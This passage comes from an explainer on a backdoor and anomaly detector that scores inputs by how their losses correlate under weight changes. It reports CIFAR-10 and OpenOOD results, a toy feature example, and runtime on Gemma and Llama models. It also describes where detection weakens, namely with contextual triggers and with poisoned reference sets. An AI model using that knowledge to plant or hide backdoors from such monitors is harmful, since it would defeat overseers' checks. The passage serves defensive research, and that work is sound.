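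For each method that scores individual inputs, including STRIP, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This requires knowing which test images are backdoored. In practice, a threshold set on normal inputs alone would probably give lower ratings.

None of the seven existing defences measures distance between activations, so the comparison does not show that nearest neighbours work better on loss correlations than on the same networks' activations. Several of the defences repair the network instead of flagging inputs. One of them reached 0.931 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the concordance score, but averaged 0.800 over all the networks.

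With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the best single-input score averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest existing defence. The nearest-neighbour version reached 0.70. These low results may partly reflect weak attacks, because even a perfect detector cannot exceed 0.70 if a backdoor works on only 40% of triggered images.

The method needs few reference images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues averaged correlations by class and reached an AUROC of 98.8% with 50 reference images on one backdoored CIFAR-10 network. But the reference set must be clean. When 5% of the reference images carried the same trigger as the test images, AUROC for this version fell from 99.7% to 87.8%, because backdoored test images then correlated with the triggered reference images.

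### New inputs and new computations

Lyons Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on the OpenOOD benchmark. An unfamiliar object often makes a classifier uncertain, so they recorded changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss on one label. The table gives AUROC.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
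| Nearest neighbours on activations | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| Response to weight changes, one input at a time | 86.5% | 90.4% | 79.7% | 81.1% |
| Response to weight changes, all inputs together | 85.2% | 93.9% | 76.9% | 86.2% |

Ordinary nearest neighbours did better than the new method on near-OOD images, by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10. On far-OOD images, the new method did slightly better on CIFAR-10 and clearly better on CIFAR-100, but only when it used all the test images together.

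A lower near-OOD score is not necessarily a fault in a detector of novel computations, as the wolf labelled "dog" shows. An AUROC of 86.5% still means that the method usually scores unfamiliar objects higher than familiar ones, but the benchmark cannot show whether this is because the network processed the unfamiliar objects in a new way or because they contained something new.

The three-feature network shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose its output is now a weighted sum without a cap, with weights of 1 for wings, 1 for the checkerboard and 0 for snow. Small, independent changes of equal size to the three weights affect the reference airplane's loss only through the wings weight. The loss on the truck with the checkerboard depends on a different weight, so its correlation with the reference airplane's loss is 0. For the airplane over snow, the correlation is $1/\sqrt2$,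 or 0.71, and it falls to 0.45 if the snow activation is 2. Loss correlation therefore ranks the two photographs correctly even in the case where distance between activations got the order wrong.

But the harmless airplane does not reach a correlation of 1. Snow does not affect the original network's answer, but it does once its weight changes from zero. No reference image contains snow, so this direction is flat and the sampling procedure allows larger changes to the snow weight. If the procedure varies the snow weight twice as much as the wing weight, the correlation falls to 0.45 even when the snow activation is 1. An unfamiliar but irrelevant feature can therefore raise the anomaly score, and a detector with a strict threshold would flag both photographs.

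One robustness test suggests that changes in appearance need not matter much. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added noise to all the reference images but not to the test images, and the average correlation still separated clean images from backdoored ones with an AUROC of 98.5%. Averaging by class was less robust, with the AUROC falling to 71.7% at the highest noise level. The test shows that backdoored images still ranked as more anomalous, but not how many clean images would have been flagged. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did not run a full-spectrum benchmark, which would test the effect of changes in appearance more directly.

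They did compare several kinds of anomaly in a single CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor. They mapped clean images, backdoored images, adversarial images and photographs of house numbers, based on the correlations between all their losses. The images grouped mainly by predicted class. Within each class, clean and adversarial images formed separate subgroups, and backdoored images separated clearly from clean images of the class the backdoor imitates. The house numbers formed groups far from the rest.

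The map therefore contains information that a single anomaly score leaves out. A backdoored image and a house number can be equally far from the reference set, but in different directions. Someone who has collected many alarms could look for groups and inspect a few examples from each. This would not help with the first alarm, and its error rate has not yet been measured, since the evidence is a picture of one network.

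### The cost of changing the weights

Detectors on activations usually run the model once per input, while the loss-based method runs it once for every alteration of the weights. On a single H100 processor, the loss-based method with 1,000 alterations took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors on activations. It took 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. These are averages over 939 prompts that shared the same alterations, so scoring one prompt on its own would take longer.

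Image classifiers take much less time. A small residual network took 0.12 seconds per image with 2,000 alterations, or about 0.015 seconds with 250, which performed nearly as well.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a low-compute detector on activations, with a low threshold, and applying their method only to the inputs it flags. This would work well for the simple trigger after enough training, when the low-compute detectors had AUROCs above 94%. It would save little compute on the contextual trigger. With an AUROC of 55%, the Mahalanobis distance would probably have to flag most of the normal prompts to avoid missing many of the backdoored ones.
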